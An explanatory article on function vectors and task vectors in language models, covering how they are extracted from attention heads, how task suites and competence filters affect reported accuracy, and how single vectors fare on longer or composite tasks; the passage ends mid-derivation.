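# How evaluation choices shape claims that function vectors generalize across tasks

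## What function vectors are and what it means for them to generalize

A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task inside a language model. Researchers extract it from the model's activations (the intermediate values computed on the way to its output) while the model processes worked examples of the task. If they add the vector to the activations for a prompt that has no useful examples, the model often performs the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and the usual extraction method. At about the same time, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) described the closely related task vector.

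Both papers claimed that function vectors exist for many tasks and in several models, and Todd and colleagues reported that the vectors even worked in prompts that looked nothing like the examples they came from. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) still sums up earlier work by saying that adding a function vector "robustly induces function execution for various tasks". How well this claim holds up depends a good deal on the evaluator's choice of tasks, models, settings, the prompt that receives the vector, the rule for counting an answer as correct, and the vectors used for comparison. To understand why these choices matter, we first need to know how a function vector is made and what "generalizes" might mean.

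### In-context learning, attention heads and the residual stream

In-context learning is when a model performs a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the prompt "big → small, early → late, hot →", a capable model will probably continue with "cold". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer from the pairs that it should give an opposite. The new input, "hot", is the query. A zero-shot prompt contains the query but no examples. Here it would be "hot →", which doesn't show whether an opposite, a synonym or a French translation should follow.

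Inside the model, text becomes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token position has its own running vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind all the models discussed here, this running vector has the name residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. For the last token of the prompt, Todd and colleagues write the state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

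Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the state after the previous layer, $m_\ell$ is the output of a block that processes each token position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in layer $\ell$. Only attention heads move information from one token position to another. At the arrow after "hot", anything the model has picked up about opposites must therefore have come from the earlier pairs through these heads, which makes them the natural place to look for it.

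GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model that Todd and colleagues studied in most detail, has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each, for a total of 448. Its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at every position.

### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues begin with averages. For a task such as antonyms they take 100 prompts, each with ten example pairs and a query, and keep to prompts for which the model ranks the right answer highest. They record what every head outputs at the last token and take the mean:

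$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

where $P_t$ is the set of prompts for task $t$. The word pairs and the query differ from prompt to prompt, so the mean should keep mainly what the prompts have in common. That includes the task. It also includes the template, and perhaps a general leaning towards the kind of word that can be an answer, which is one reason why later tests of these vectors get complicated.

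Next comes the question of which heads matter. For this Todd and colleagues use shuffled-label prompts, whose answers they have randomly reassigned: "big → late, early → small" and so on, with "hot →" at the end. The format is intact and so are the possible answers, but the mapping from input to answer is gone. They run the model on such a prompt and note the probability of the right answer. Then they run the same prompt again with a single change: they replace the output of one head with that head's average from the good prompts. The difference is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

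$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here, $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$ after the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, and $:=$ marks the replacement. If "cold" had a probability of 0.10 before the replacement and 0.13 after it, the head's effect on that prompt would be 0.03. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) restate the method and specify that this is the probability of the answer's first token, not of the whole answer.

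One prompt says little about a head, so Todd and colleagues average the effect over 25 shuffled-label prompts per task and then over tasks. The result is the average indirect effect (AIE):

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p_{t,i})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, and $\tilde p_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th shuffled prompt for task $t$. For GPT-J, $n$ is 18, and on each of these tasks the model, given ten examples, does better than always guessing the most common answer. Because the score is averaged across tasks, a head that raises the right answer's probability by 0.18 on antonyms and has no effect on the other 17 tasks has an average indirect effect of 0.01, the same as a head that raises it by 0.01 on every task. A high rank therefore shows that a head matters on at least one task, but we have to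 look at each task separately to learn whether it matters on all of them.

The last step of the extraction is a sum. Todd and colleagues take the heads with the highest average indirect effect, call this set $\mathcal A$, and add up their average outputs for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a small set of attention heads on a given task. In GPT-J the set has ten heads, about 2% of the total, because accuracy on most tasks levels off at around that number. Larger models use more heads, with 20 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Outputs from different layers can be added because all heads write into the same residual stream. The set of heads stays the same for every task and only the averages change, so in GPT-J the antonym vector and the vector for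 capital cities come from the same ten heads.

Using the vector means adding it to the state at the last token of a new prompt, after one chosen layer: $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$. In GPT-J that is layer 9, roughly a third of the way through, and the later layers then run as normal. The answer counts as correct if the top next token after "hot →" is now the first token of "cold". The heads are selected under different conditions from those in which they are used. Each head is chosen because it helps on its own, as a replacement, in a prompt with scrambled examples. The finished vector combines all ten heads and is added, often to a prompt with no examples. The formulas don't guarantee that what helps in the scrambled prompt will also help in the one without examples, so this has to be measured.

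Later papers use the same name for vectors built in different ways. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, skip the averaging and sum the heads' outputs on a single prompt. They find that these vectors are close to a weighted sum of vectors, one for each example in the prompt. The average cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original was at least 0.925, where 1 would mean the same direction. When they put the reconstructed vector into zero-shot prompts, it kept most of the original's effect. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) follows the original recipe but selects the heads separately for each task. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, applies the name to a mean-difference vector, which involves no selection of heads. Comparing accuracies across these papers therefore partly means comparing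 different kinds of vectors.

### The task vector of Hendel and colleagues

Hendel and colleagues skip head selection and use the whole hidden state. In one of their examples, the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" maps foods to colours. The hidden state at the final arrow, somewhere in the middle layers, should contain the rule. But it may also contain information about corn, and perhaps about the answer, "Yellow". Copying that state into a new prompt would then carry over part of the answer along with the rule.

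They avoid this by using a dummy query. They run the examples with an unrelated item at the end, "Plum →", and save the state at the last arrow after layer $L$. Then they run the model on "Corn →" alone and, at the same layer, replace the arrow's state with the saved one. The remaining layers can still use "Corn" through attention, but the prompt no longer contains the examples. An alternative, blocking attention to the query while keeping it in the prompt, worked poorly. They choose the $L$ that performs best on a development set.

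Hendel and colleagues write the underlying hypothesis as $T([S, x]) = f(x; \mathcal A(S))$. The left side is the ordinary model $T$ given the examples $S$ and the query $x$. On the right side, the early layers compress the examples into a vector $\mathcal A(S)$, and the later layers apply the rule in that vector to the query. (This $\mathcal A$ is a procedure, not the set of heads above.) If the equation held exactly, the model would do as well with the copied vector as with real examples.

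Task vectors come fairly close to matching the accuracy that models get from in-context examples. Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks, including antonyms, translation, capital cities and picking the first letter in a list, on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the task vector, the models kept about 80–90% of their ordinary in-context accuracy; without it, they reached only 10–20%. In LLaMA 13B, average accuracy across tasks was about 15% without the vector, 79% with it and 87% with real examples. Results varied widely around such averages. On English-to-Spanish translation, the smallest of their Pythia models got 26% with the vector and 76% with examples. Every answer in these tests was a single token long, and Hendel and colleagues leave open whether one vector is enough for more complex tasks.

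The two kinds of vector enter the model differently, and Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, capture this in one line:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

For function vectors $\alpha$ is 1, so the vector is added to the existing state. For task vectors $\alpha$ is 0, so the new state replaces whatever the model had computed at that position. The strength $\lambda$ is normally 1 in both cases. A task vector also contains everything that was in the residual stream at that layer for one particular prompt, whereas a function vector contains only the average contribution of a few heads. A result for one therefore suggests, but does not establish, the same result for the other.

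### Four claims behind one word

The claim that function vectors generalize can mean any of four things. These are easy to confuse, and evidence for one can give almost no support to another.

The most common claim of generalization is that the extraction method works on many tasks, producing a working vector each time it is run on a new one. Todd and colleagues assembled over 40 tasks to support this. Each vector is used only on the task it was extracted from, so the antonym vector, for example, only has to produce antonyms. Adding more tasks therefore tests the extraction method more thoroughly but doesn't show how widely any single vector applies.

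In a claim about many contexts, the vector stays fixed and the prompt changes. For example, researchers extract the antonym vector from lists of word pairs, then add it to a zero-shot prompt, a differently worded template, or an ordinary sentence. Todd and colleagues call this portability. Nadaf criticizes earlier studies for evaluating vectors almost exclusively on the template they were extracted from. That is a bit unfair to Todd and colleagues, who also tried 20 other templates and natural sentences, but Nadaf's design is more systematic. It uses eight templates for each of 12 tasks in six models, with every template serving as both source and target, for a total of 4,032 pairs.

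Context can also mean how the model learns what the task is. Davidson and colleagues compared vectors extracted from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with vectors extracted from examples. The two kinds of prompt mostly led to different top heads, though they should have led to much the same ones if a function vector were the model's single representation of a task. Of the top 20 heads, examples and instructions shared seven in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and only four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two forms of prompting trigger partly overlapping mechanisms. A vector that works in many contexts can still depend on the kind of prompt that produced it.

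Another claim is that the same few heads serve many tasks. The original method assumes this by using one set of heads for every task, so a fair test has to choose the heads on some tasks and check them on others. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) did this in 12 models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They scored heads on 26 tasks, disabled the top ones by fixing their outputs at an average value, and measured ten-example accuracy on 19 other tasks. Accuracy dropped far more than after disabling random heads. This is good evidence that some heads matter well beyond the tasks used to select them, although 11 of the 19 tasks came from the same collection and four more were variations on it. Disabling a head shows that the model needs it for in-context learning, but not that the head's output is enough to trigger a task.

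How widely tasks share heads seems to depend on the model, too. Da Silva and colleagues found that tasks shared a few heads in GPT-J, as Todd and colleagues had. In Llama 3.1 8B, the important heads varied from task to task.

Another claim is that the vectors work across many models. Todd and colleagues tested five models from three families, and Hendel and colleagues tested seven, also from three. Da Silva and colleagues extended the tests to as many as 36 models from 14 families and found that the effectiveness of both kinds of vector varied widely among them. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that an attempt to make function vectors trigger tasks in zero-shot prompts failed on the Gemma 3 models.

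Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose that in some model every task has a working vector, but each vector needs its own heads. The method then covers many tasks, but the idea of a small shared mechanism is wrong for that model. An evaluator who picks heads separately for each task, as *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* does, could not detect this from accuracy alone. Or suppose that a vector works perfectly in zero-shot prompts but fails in ordinary sentences. A table of 40 tasks, all tested zero-shot, would not reveal the failure. The sentence about "various tasks" in the 2026 paper on negation also mentions zero-shot contexts, so it claims breadth over both tasks and contexts.

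### Two ways of putting accuracies on one scale

Suppose a function vector brings a model to 60% accuracy. Whether this is impressive depends on the model's accuracy without the vector and on the highest accuracy it could reach. Two measures take this into account, and they often disagree.

Headroom recovered is the accuracy gained from the vector, divided by the gap between accuracy without it and the ceiling:

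$$\text{headroom recovered} = \frac{\text{with vector} - \text{without vector}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{without vector}}$$

The share of few-shot accuracy is simpler. It divides accuracy with the vector by the same model's accuracy when it has real examples:

$$\text{share of few-shot accuracy} = \frac{\text{with vector}}{\text{with real examples}}$$

Suppose a model gets 40% right without the vector, 60% with it and 80% with real examples, and we treat 80% as the ceiling. The vector gains 20 of a possible 40 points, so it recovers 50% of the headroom. Its share of few-shot accuracy is 60/80, or 75%. A vector with no effect would recover 0% of the headroom but still have a 50% share of few-shot accuracy, because the model gets 40% right without it.

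The per-task results of Hendel and colleagues show how much this matters. The first three numeric columns are their accuracies. The two measures are calculated from these, with accuracy on real examples as the ceiling.

| Task and model | Without vector | With vector | With real examples | Headroom recovered | Share of few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, LLaMA 13B | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 90% | 93% |
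| Antonyms, GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 71% | 87% |
| First letter of a list, LLaMA 30B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 50% | 98% |
| English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 24% | 34% |
| Next letter of the alphabet, GPT-J | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 120% | 116% |

The choice of measure hardly matters for antonyms in LLaMA 13B, because the model could do little without the vector. It matters more in GPT-J, which gets 43% of antonyms right without the vector. The most extreme case is the first letter in a list. The model already had 96% without the vector, so the vector had almost nothing left to trigger, even though a share of 98% looks impressive.

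Headroom, however, is unstable when the gap is small. In the same row, the gap is only four points, so two more correct answers in a hundred would have raised the figure from 50% to 100%. When the gap is zero, headroom is undefined. Both measures can also exceed 100%, as they did on the task of giving the next letter of the alphabet, where GPT-J did better with the vector than with real examples.

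The choice of measure and ceiling therefore matters. Da Silva and colleagues report a share, which they call "performance recovery", and divide by five-example accuracy. But they build their function vectors from ten examples, which tend to work slightly better than five, so their figures slightly overstate how well the vectors perform, as they point out. In their main tests, Todd and colleagues count only queries that the model gets right when it has ten examples. The ceiling is then 100%, so plain accuracy is a kind of share.

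Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, consider a task vector to have formed if performance with it is close to in-context performance and better than zero-shot performance. The second condition rules out vectors that have no effect, but it does not set a minimum improvement. On the first-letter task in LLaMA 30B, an improvement of two points would be enough.

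## Choosing and filtering the tasks

Todd and colleagues assembled over 40 tasks, but many differ only in the length of a list or the target language, so the collection has fewer than 40 kinds of task. They also removed tasks and queries that the models got wrong even with examples. Repetition and filtering both change what an average over the collection means, though they don't always raise it.

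### What the 40 tasks are

In an abstractive task, the model has to produce something that isn't in the prompt, such as an antonym. In an extractive task, the answer is already there and the model has to pick it out, for instance by giving the last item of "apple, chair, dog". The full collection has at least 56 datasets: Davidson and colleagues, who reuse it, list 50 and name six more that they left out. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues plot ten-example accuracy on 52 tasks and results with function vectors on 40 of these, 18 abstractive and 22 extractive. (They test two others, giving the next or the previous item in a sequence, in a separate experiment.) Sorted by what the model has to do, the 40 tasks fall into about nine kinds:

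| Kind | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Word relations | antonym, synonym | 2 |
| Translation | English to French, German, Spanish | 3 |
| Inflection | present to past, singular to plural | 2 |
| Letter case | capitalize, capitalize first letter, lowercase first letter | 3 |
| Facts | capital, currency, country of a landmark, country of a park, US state of a national park, maker of a product, sport of an athlete | 7 |
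| Text classification | sentiment of a film review | 1 |
| Position in a list | first or last of three or five, middle of three | 5 |
| Category in a list | seven pairs of categories, each with lists of three and five | 14 |
| Named entities | the person, place or organization in a sentence | 3 |

Someone else might group the tasks differently, perhaps by separating facts about places from facts about people. But even a very cautious grouping, which merges only the three-item and five-item versions of the same list task, reduces the 40 tasks to 31. The paper also describes two of the letter-case tasks, "capitalize" and "capitalize first letter", in almost the same way.

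The largest group may be even less varied than it looks. In each of its 14 tasks, the list contains one word from the right category, such as fruit, and the rest come from a single other category, such as animals. A model could therefore get every answer right by picking the odd one out, without identifying fruit as the target category. This is plausible, because when Davidson and colleagues gave a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, examples from the tasks in this collection and asked it to write instructions for them, one of its instructions was "Find the odd one out among these words". High accuracy on all 14 tasks could thus reflect anywhere from one to 14 functions.

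Hendel and colleagues use a smaller but more balanced suite of 18 tasks. Six are operations on letters, which they call algorithmic: first in a list, last in a list, next letter, previous letter, to uppercase and to lowercase. The other 12 include four each on translation, on grammar and word relations, and on factual knowledge. Some tasks are closely related here too, such as French to English and Spanish to English.

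Both groups acknowledge that their tasks are simple, and Davidson and colleagues say the same of the collection they inherited. Small suites of familiar tasks are still in use. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a new way to choose heads and build function vectors, and compares it with the original method in GPT-J and Gemma 2 2B on six tasks: antonyms, past tense, English to French, and the capital, language and currency of a country. Six tasks may be enough to compare two extraction methods, but these six provide little evidence about generalization across a broad range of tasks, because three of them start from the name of a country.

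### Counting variants once or many times

An ordinary average gives every dataset the same weight, so a kind of task with many variants counts once for each variant. Picking a category from a list accounts for 14 of the 40 GPT-J tasks, or 35% of the average. If each of the nine kinds of task counted once, that share would be 11%. A vector that scored ten points higher on these 14 tasks and the same on the rest would raise the ordinary average by 3.5 points and the average over kinds by 1.1.

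We can check the effect of weighting using the per-task results of Hendel and colleagues. In LLaMA 13B, mean accuracy with the task vector was 82% on algorithmic tasks, 76% on knowledge, 88.5% on grammar and word relations, and 69.5% on translation. The average over all 18 tasks is 79.3%, and the average of the four category means is 79.0%, so the weighting makes almost no difference for this suite.

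The choice of tasks could easily have changed the average. With the vector, the same model got 100% on giving the next letter of the alphabet and 34% on giving the previous letter. Adding nine variants of the next-letter task, each also scoring 100%, would have made the average 86%. Adding nine variants of the previous-letter task instead, each scoring 34%, would have made it 64%. Both suites would have 27 tasks and cover the same kinds of task, but their averages would differ by 22 points.

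This example also shows why we shouldn't merge all tasks that look similar. Most people would group next letter with previous letter, but the vector worked far better on next letter, partly because the model itself is worse at going backwards. Even with examples, its accuracy on previous letter is 50%. Variants are useful for testing how reliable a vector is within one kind of task, but they shouldn't count as separate evidence that the method covers many kinds. Reporting the average and spread for each kind would show that reliability without counting each variant as a new kind of task.

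### What the filters remove

Todd and colleagues test a vector on a task only if the model's accuracy with ten examples beats always guessing the most common answer. For GPT-J, this removes 12 of the 52 tasks. They also use the same rule to choose the 18 tasks for ranking GPT-J's heads.

Eight of the 12 missing tasks depend on individual letters or alphabetical order, such as capitalizing the second letter of a word or finding the alphabetically first word in a list. The other four are picking the middle item of five, answering multiple-choice questions, and naming the instrument or the occupation of a well-known person. The remaining claim is therefore about tasks that GPT-J can do, which underrepresent spelling because GPT-J is bad at it.

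The test is lenient for tasks with a different answer for almost every query, and much stricter for tasks with only a few labels. The capitals dataset has 197 countries. If no two share a capital, always guessing the most common answer gives about 0.5% accuracy, so a model that got 5% of the capitals right would pass comfortably. On a sentiment dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the model would have to beat 50%.

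Filtering also gives each model its own set of tasks. Todd and colleagues show function vector results on 40 tasks for GPT-J, 44 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 42 for the 70-billion-parameter version. When filtering removes a weaker model's hardest tasks, that model's average rises, which slightly biases the comparison with a stronger model in its favor.

Hendel and colleagues, by contrast, report all 18 of their tasks for every model, including the previous-letter task that most of the models do badly on. If they had dropped it for LLaMA 13B, the average with the vector would have risen from 79% to 82%.

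The filter on queries, in the main tests, leaves out any that the model gets wrong after ten examples. If GPT-J doesn't know the capital of Bhutan, then Bhutan isn't in the test. Let $c$ be the model's accuracy with examples, $A_{\text{kept}}$ the vector's accuracy on the queries that survive the filter, and $A_{\text{dropped}}$ its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on all queries is then

$$A_{\text{all}} = c\,A_{\text{kept}} + (1-c)\,A_{\text{dropped}}$$

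Suppose the model answers 60% of queries correctly when given examples, and the vector gets 80% of those queries right but only 5% of the others. The vector's accuracy is 50% on all queries, but 80% if the test keeps only the queries that the model answers correctly with examples. On the previous-letter task in LLaMA 13B, this filter could raise the vector's accuracy from 34% to as much as 68%, if all its correct answers were among the half that the model gets right with examples.

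Todd and colleagues address this objection in an appendix, where they repeat the zero-shot tests on GPT-J without the query filter. They find very similar accuracy, with slight drops on a few tasks. By the formula, this can happen either because GPT-J answers nearly every query correctly when it has examples, so the filter removes little, or because the vector does about as well on the queries that GPT-J gets wrong even with examples.

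In the second case, the filter would make the vector look worse relative to real examples. Say the vector gets 48% with or without the filter, and the model gets 75% of all queries right with examples. The vector then reaches 48% of few-shot accuracy on the filtered queries, where the model by definition gets 100% with examples, but 64% on all queries. The appendix is a good answer to the worry about queries, at least for GPT-J in zero-shot prompts. It doesn't cover the 12 missing tasks, because they were never tested.

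Other choices come earlier, when researchers build the datasets:

- For antonyms and synonyms, Todd and colleagues keep only pairs in which both words are single tokens. This leaves 2,398 antonym pairs and 2,881 synonym pairs, and tilts both datasets towards short, common words. The results say less about rarer words that the model has to assemble from pieces. Other tasks have no such limit, so the rule of scoring only the first token matters more there.
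- Where a word had several valid answers, they keep one, which GPT-4 chose and a person checked. The antonym data originally paired "simple" with both "difficult" and "complex". A model that gives the discarded answer now gets no credit, so this probably lowers accuracy.
- They remove cognates from the translation datasets. A model could get many of these right by copying the English word, so removing them makes the test harder and the result more convincing.
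- In the named-entity tasks, they use only sentences with a single person, place or organization of the relevant type. This avoids ambiguous answers, but it also means that the model never has to choose between two people.

Hendel and colleagues use only single-token answers, so their high averages don't show whether a vector can get a model to produce a longer answer correctly.

### The six featured tasks and the other 34

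Todd and colleagues focus most of their analysis on six tasks they call representative: antonyms, capitalization, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals. They also report an average for 34 additional tasks. For GPT-J, these should be the other 12 abstractive tasks and the 22 extractive ones, since the full set of 40 has 18 abstractive and 22 extractive tasks. The table gives accuracy with the function vector.

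| Model and prompt | Six featured tasks | 34 other tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, zero-shot | 57.5% | 46.1% | 11.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot | 83.8% | 74.2% | 9.6 |
| GPT-J, shuffled labels | 90.8% | 80.4% | 10.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled labels | 96.5% | 93.0% | 3.5 |

The featured tasks do better in every row. Weighted by the number of tasks, the zero-shot average over all 40 would be 47.8% in GPT-J and 75.6% in Llama 2 70B, about ten and eight points below the figures for the six featured tasks. These gaps matter, but they don't overturn the finding, because even the lower figures are impressive for prompts with no examples. Scores also vary far more within the featured group than between the two groups. In another zero-shot test on GPT-J, the score was 20% with the past-tense vector and 83% with the vector for capitals.

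The six featured tasks and the other 34 aren't quite comparable. All six were among the 18 tasks that Todd and colleagues used to rank GPT-J's heads, so the heads were selected partly for being good at them. Only 12 of the other 34 were used in the ranking. The remaining 22 are extractive tasks, and they partly test whether heads chosen on some tasks work for others. Todd and colleagues report that GPT-J picked out the right item on these tasks much more often with the vectors than without them, which is better evidence for shared heads than the results on the featured six.

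The vectors' effect on accuracy across all 34 tasks is harder to determine. On the featured six, GPT-J scored 5.5% in zero-shot prompts without a vector, so nearly all of the 57.5% it scored with one is a gain. Todd and colleagues plot baselines for the other tasks individually but don't average them. These baselines can be high on extractive tasks. In tests by Hendel and colleagues, LLaMA 13B with no examples and no vector gave the first letter of a list 77% of the time, though it gave the last letter only 7% of the time. Without an average baseline, we can't calculate the headroom recovered, so 46.1% could reflect a large improvement or a fairly modest one.

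Averages also hide outright failures. Todd and colleagues name four tasks on which the function vector had little effect in GPT-J: lowercasing the first letter, naming an athlete's sport, synonyms and sentiment. GPT-J had passed the ten-example test on all four, so lack of ability can't be the whole explanation. The four are a tenth of the 40 tasks overall, but all of them are among the 18 abstractive tasks. None is among the six abstractive tasks featured as "representative", so a reader who saw only those six would not know that the function vector had failed on a third of the other 12.

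Two of the exceptions, sentiment and a person's sport, are among six datasets that Davidson and colleagues set aside as classification tasks, because each requires answers in a particular format that their short instructions often didn't specify. The other four are news topics, multiple-choice questions, and a person's instrument or occupation. News topics do not appear in the GPT-J results, and GPT-J failed the competence test on the other three. So for GPT-J, the collection contains no example of a function vector that clearly works on a classification task. The larger Llama 2 models passed the competence test on more of these tasks, and Todd and colleagues describe the results there as generally good, so this may be a weakness of GPT-J more than of function vectors.

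### When to condition on competence

Excluding tasks the model can't do is fair when the question is whether a model that performs a task from examples also holds a vector representing that task. A model that can't find the alphabetically first word in a list, even after ten examples, probably has no representation of that task to extract. A failed vector there would be evidence about the model's spelling, not about function vectors. The extraction method also needs correct answers. The filter isn't circular, because it selects tasks by accuracy with examples, which researchers measure without using the vector.

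If we want to know how many tasks function vectors work on, the same filter removes failures from the denominator. Suppose, generously, that every vector in GPT-J works except the four that Todd and colleagues name. The success rate then depends on what we count:

| Denominator | All tasks | Abstractive tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed the competence test | 36 of 40 (90%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
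| Tasks tried with examples | 36 of 52 (69%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |

These percentages are all correct, but the 90% describes only how often a vector works when the model can do the task. The lower row is more relevant to someone who wants to steer GPT-J with function vectors on a particular list of tasks, because a task the model can't do is no use to them, whatever the reason. Even the lower row covers only the 52 tasks in this collection, while a later suite has 3,096.

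Dropping the filter creates another problem, because readers can then mistake the model's failures for the vector's. LLaMA 13B gets only 34% on the previous-letter task with a task vector, but it gets only 50% with real examples, so the vector recovers 68% of few-shot accuracy. Evaluators can avoid both problems by reporting how many tasks they tried, how many the model could do with examples, and how many of those the vector worked on.

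Nadaf instead predicts the difficulty of each task before running any experiments. The suite has only 12 tasks, but they span five categories, and Nadaf included two of these expecting them to fail. One involves manipulating the characters of a word, and the other involves rewriting text in ways that take several tokens. The tasks expected to work also have predicted scores, including 0.45–0.60 for antonyms and 0.20–0.40 for synonyms. A weak result on synonyms therefore counts as a correct prediction about where function vectors stop working, and nobody has to decide afterwards whether it was an exception.

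## Testing tasks that are longer, rule-based or composite

Most tasks in the original suites take one step and have an answer of a word or two. Since 2024, researchers have also tested longer answers, rules that treat different inputs differently, and tasks that combine several operations. Single vectors often do much worse on these. Before attributing this to a limit of function vectors, we need to know whether the model can do the task from examples and whether a vector extracted another way would have worked.

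### A suite of 3,096 tasks

In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) built a suite of 3,096 tasks, far larger than any before it. They started from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example inputs and outputs written by an OpenAI model. A language model kept only the instructions that allowed at least 30 different inputs and had checkable answers. It rejected "What is the largest city on this continent?", for example, because there are fewer than 30 continents. Language models then wrote 30 input-output pairs for each remaining instruction. The tasks range from sorting lists to adding hyperbole, such as changing a description of a house from "very old" to "older than the hills".

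The experiments tested task vectors in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B, whereas the 2025 version of the study covered only Llama. Each task had ten trials, which followed the procedure of Hendel and colleagues. Each trial used eight pairs from one task: six as examples, one for the dummy query, and one to test the vector in a zero-shot prompt. The experiments didn't include function vectors, which might do better or worse.

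Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so a language model grades each answer's format and correctness separately, each from 0 to 10. On a sample of 50 answers, its grades agreed closely with those of one human annotator.

Average correctness in Llama-3-8B stayed below 3 out of 10 even at the best layer. The grader gives partial credit, so this score isn't the percentage of correct answers. The average also includes any tasks that the model does badly even with examples. Each model uses the same layer for every task (15 of 32 in Llama, 24 of 36 in Qwen), so a task with a different best layer scores lower than it could. Even so, Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that task vectors work well on only a small subset of the tasks. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, which suggests that the vector often conveys what sort of answer to give, such as a category label,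 but not how to choose it.

The results by task type are rougher because Tikhonov and colleagues group tasks by the first word of the instruction. Tasks that begin with "convert", "classify" or "analyze" improved clearly at the best layer, while "edit" and "describe" tasks scored about the same at every layer. But more than half of the suite falls under "other", and another 294 tasks begin with "given", which indicates little about what the model has to do.

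Results on individual tasks are more informative. With a task vector, Llama-3-8B turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water", labeled a World Cup headline as sports, and translated a whole sentence into French. So a long answer doesn't by itself prevent a task vector from working. In translation, the model can probably continue in French once it has produced the first few French words.

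The vector failed when the model had to treat several parts of the input separately. When asked to sort a banana, a pen and a shark by type, the model only listed them again. When asked to label each word's part of speech, it repeated the sentence. A first-token test would have counted the repeated sentence as correct, because the right answer also begins with the sentence's first word. With real examples, the model did both tasks. In Qwen-3-8B, vectors likewise worked for single steps, such as changing a sentence's point of view, but failed for sorting lists or matching entities to attributes.

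Tikhonov and colleagues can attribute these failures to the vector because they measure both its gain over the zero-shot score, $g$, and its shortfall from the score with examples, $d$, for every task. The fraction of headroom recovered is $g/(g+d)$. A vector that gains nothing and falls eight points short has failed on a task that the model can do.

### Several vectors for one answer

To find out why such tasks fail, Tikhonov and colleagues studied one in which the model reads a car advertisement and has to output the color, city and car model, in that order. They compared two ways of helping it without examples. One copied in the usual task vector at the arrow before the answer begins. The other copied in a new vector at each step, taken from the matching position in the last example's answer. For instance, the vector copied in before the model gives the city comes from the point where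 the example was about to give its own city.

The table shows the average probability of the right next token over 100 advertisements.

| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's color | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
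| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector had almost no effect, while the separate vectors helped at every step. The field names are weak evidence for separate subtasks because they are the same in every example, so a state saved just before the word "color" may simply contain that word. The values are better evidence. The example's car was green and the new one was gray, so the copied state couldn't have supplied the answer, yet the probability of the right color rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

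This supports the view of Tikhonov and colleagues that the model represents each subtask shortly before performing it. But the comparison favors the separate vectors, because each acts immediately before the token it has to influence, while the single vector acts only once, at the start. Todd and colleagues add their vector again at every new token when they test longer completions, and a fairer comparison would have included a single vector repeated in this way. The experiment shows that one vector added at the arrow isn't enough for this task, but it doesn't rule out that a single vector could be.

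### A task vector as a single example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer a more general reason why one vector might fail. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, they conjecture that a task vector acts like a single example, which the model forms by blending the examples in the original prompt. The 2026 version of the paper calls this blended example a "representative demonstration". If they are right, a vector can't trigger a task that takes more than one example to specify.

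They derive the limit in a simplified transformer with linear attention. Each example is a pair of vectors, an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i$. Up to a constant, the trained model combines $n$ examples into a matrix and applies it to the query $x_q$:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat y = W x_q$$

In this model the task vector is a weighted sum of the examples, with an input part $x_v = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and an output part $y_v = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. When it replaces the examples, it is the only pair left, and the matrix becomes

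$$W_v = y_v x_v^\top$$

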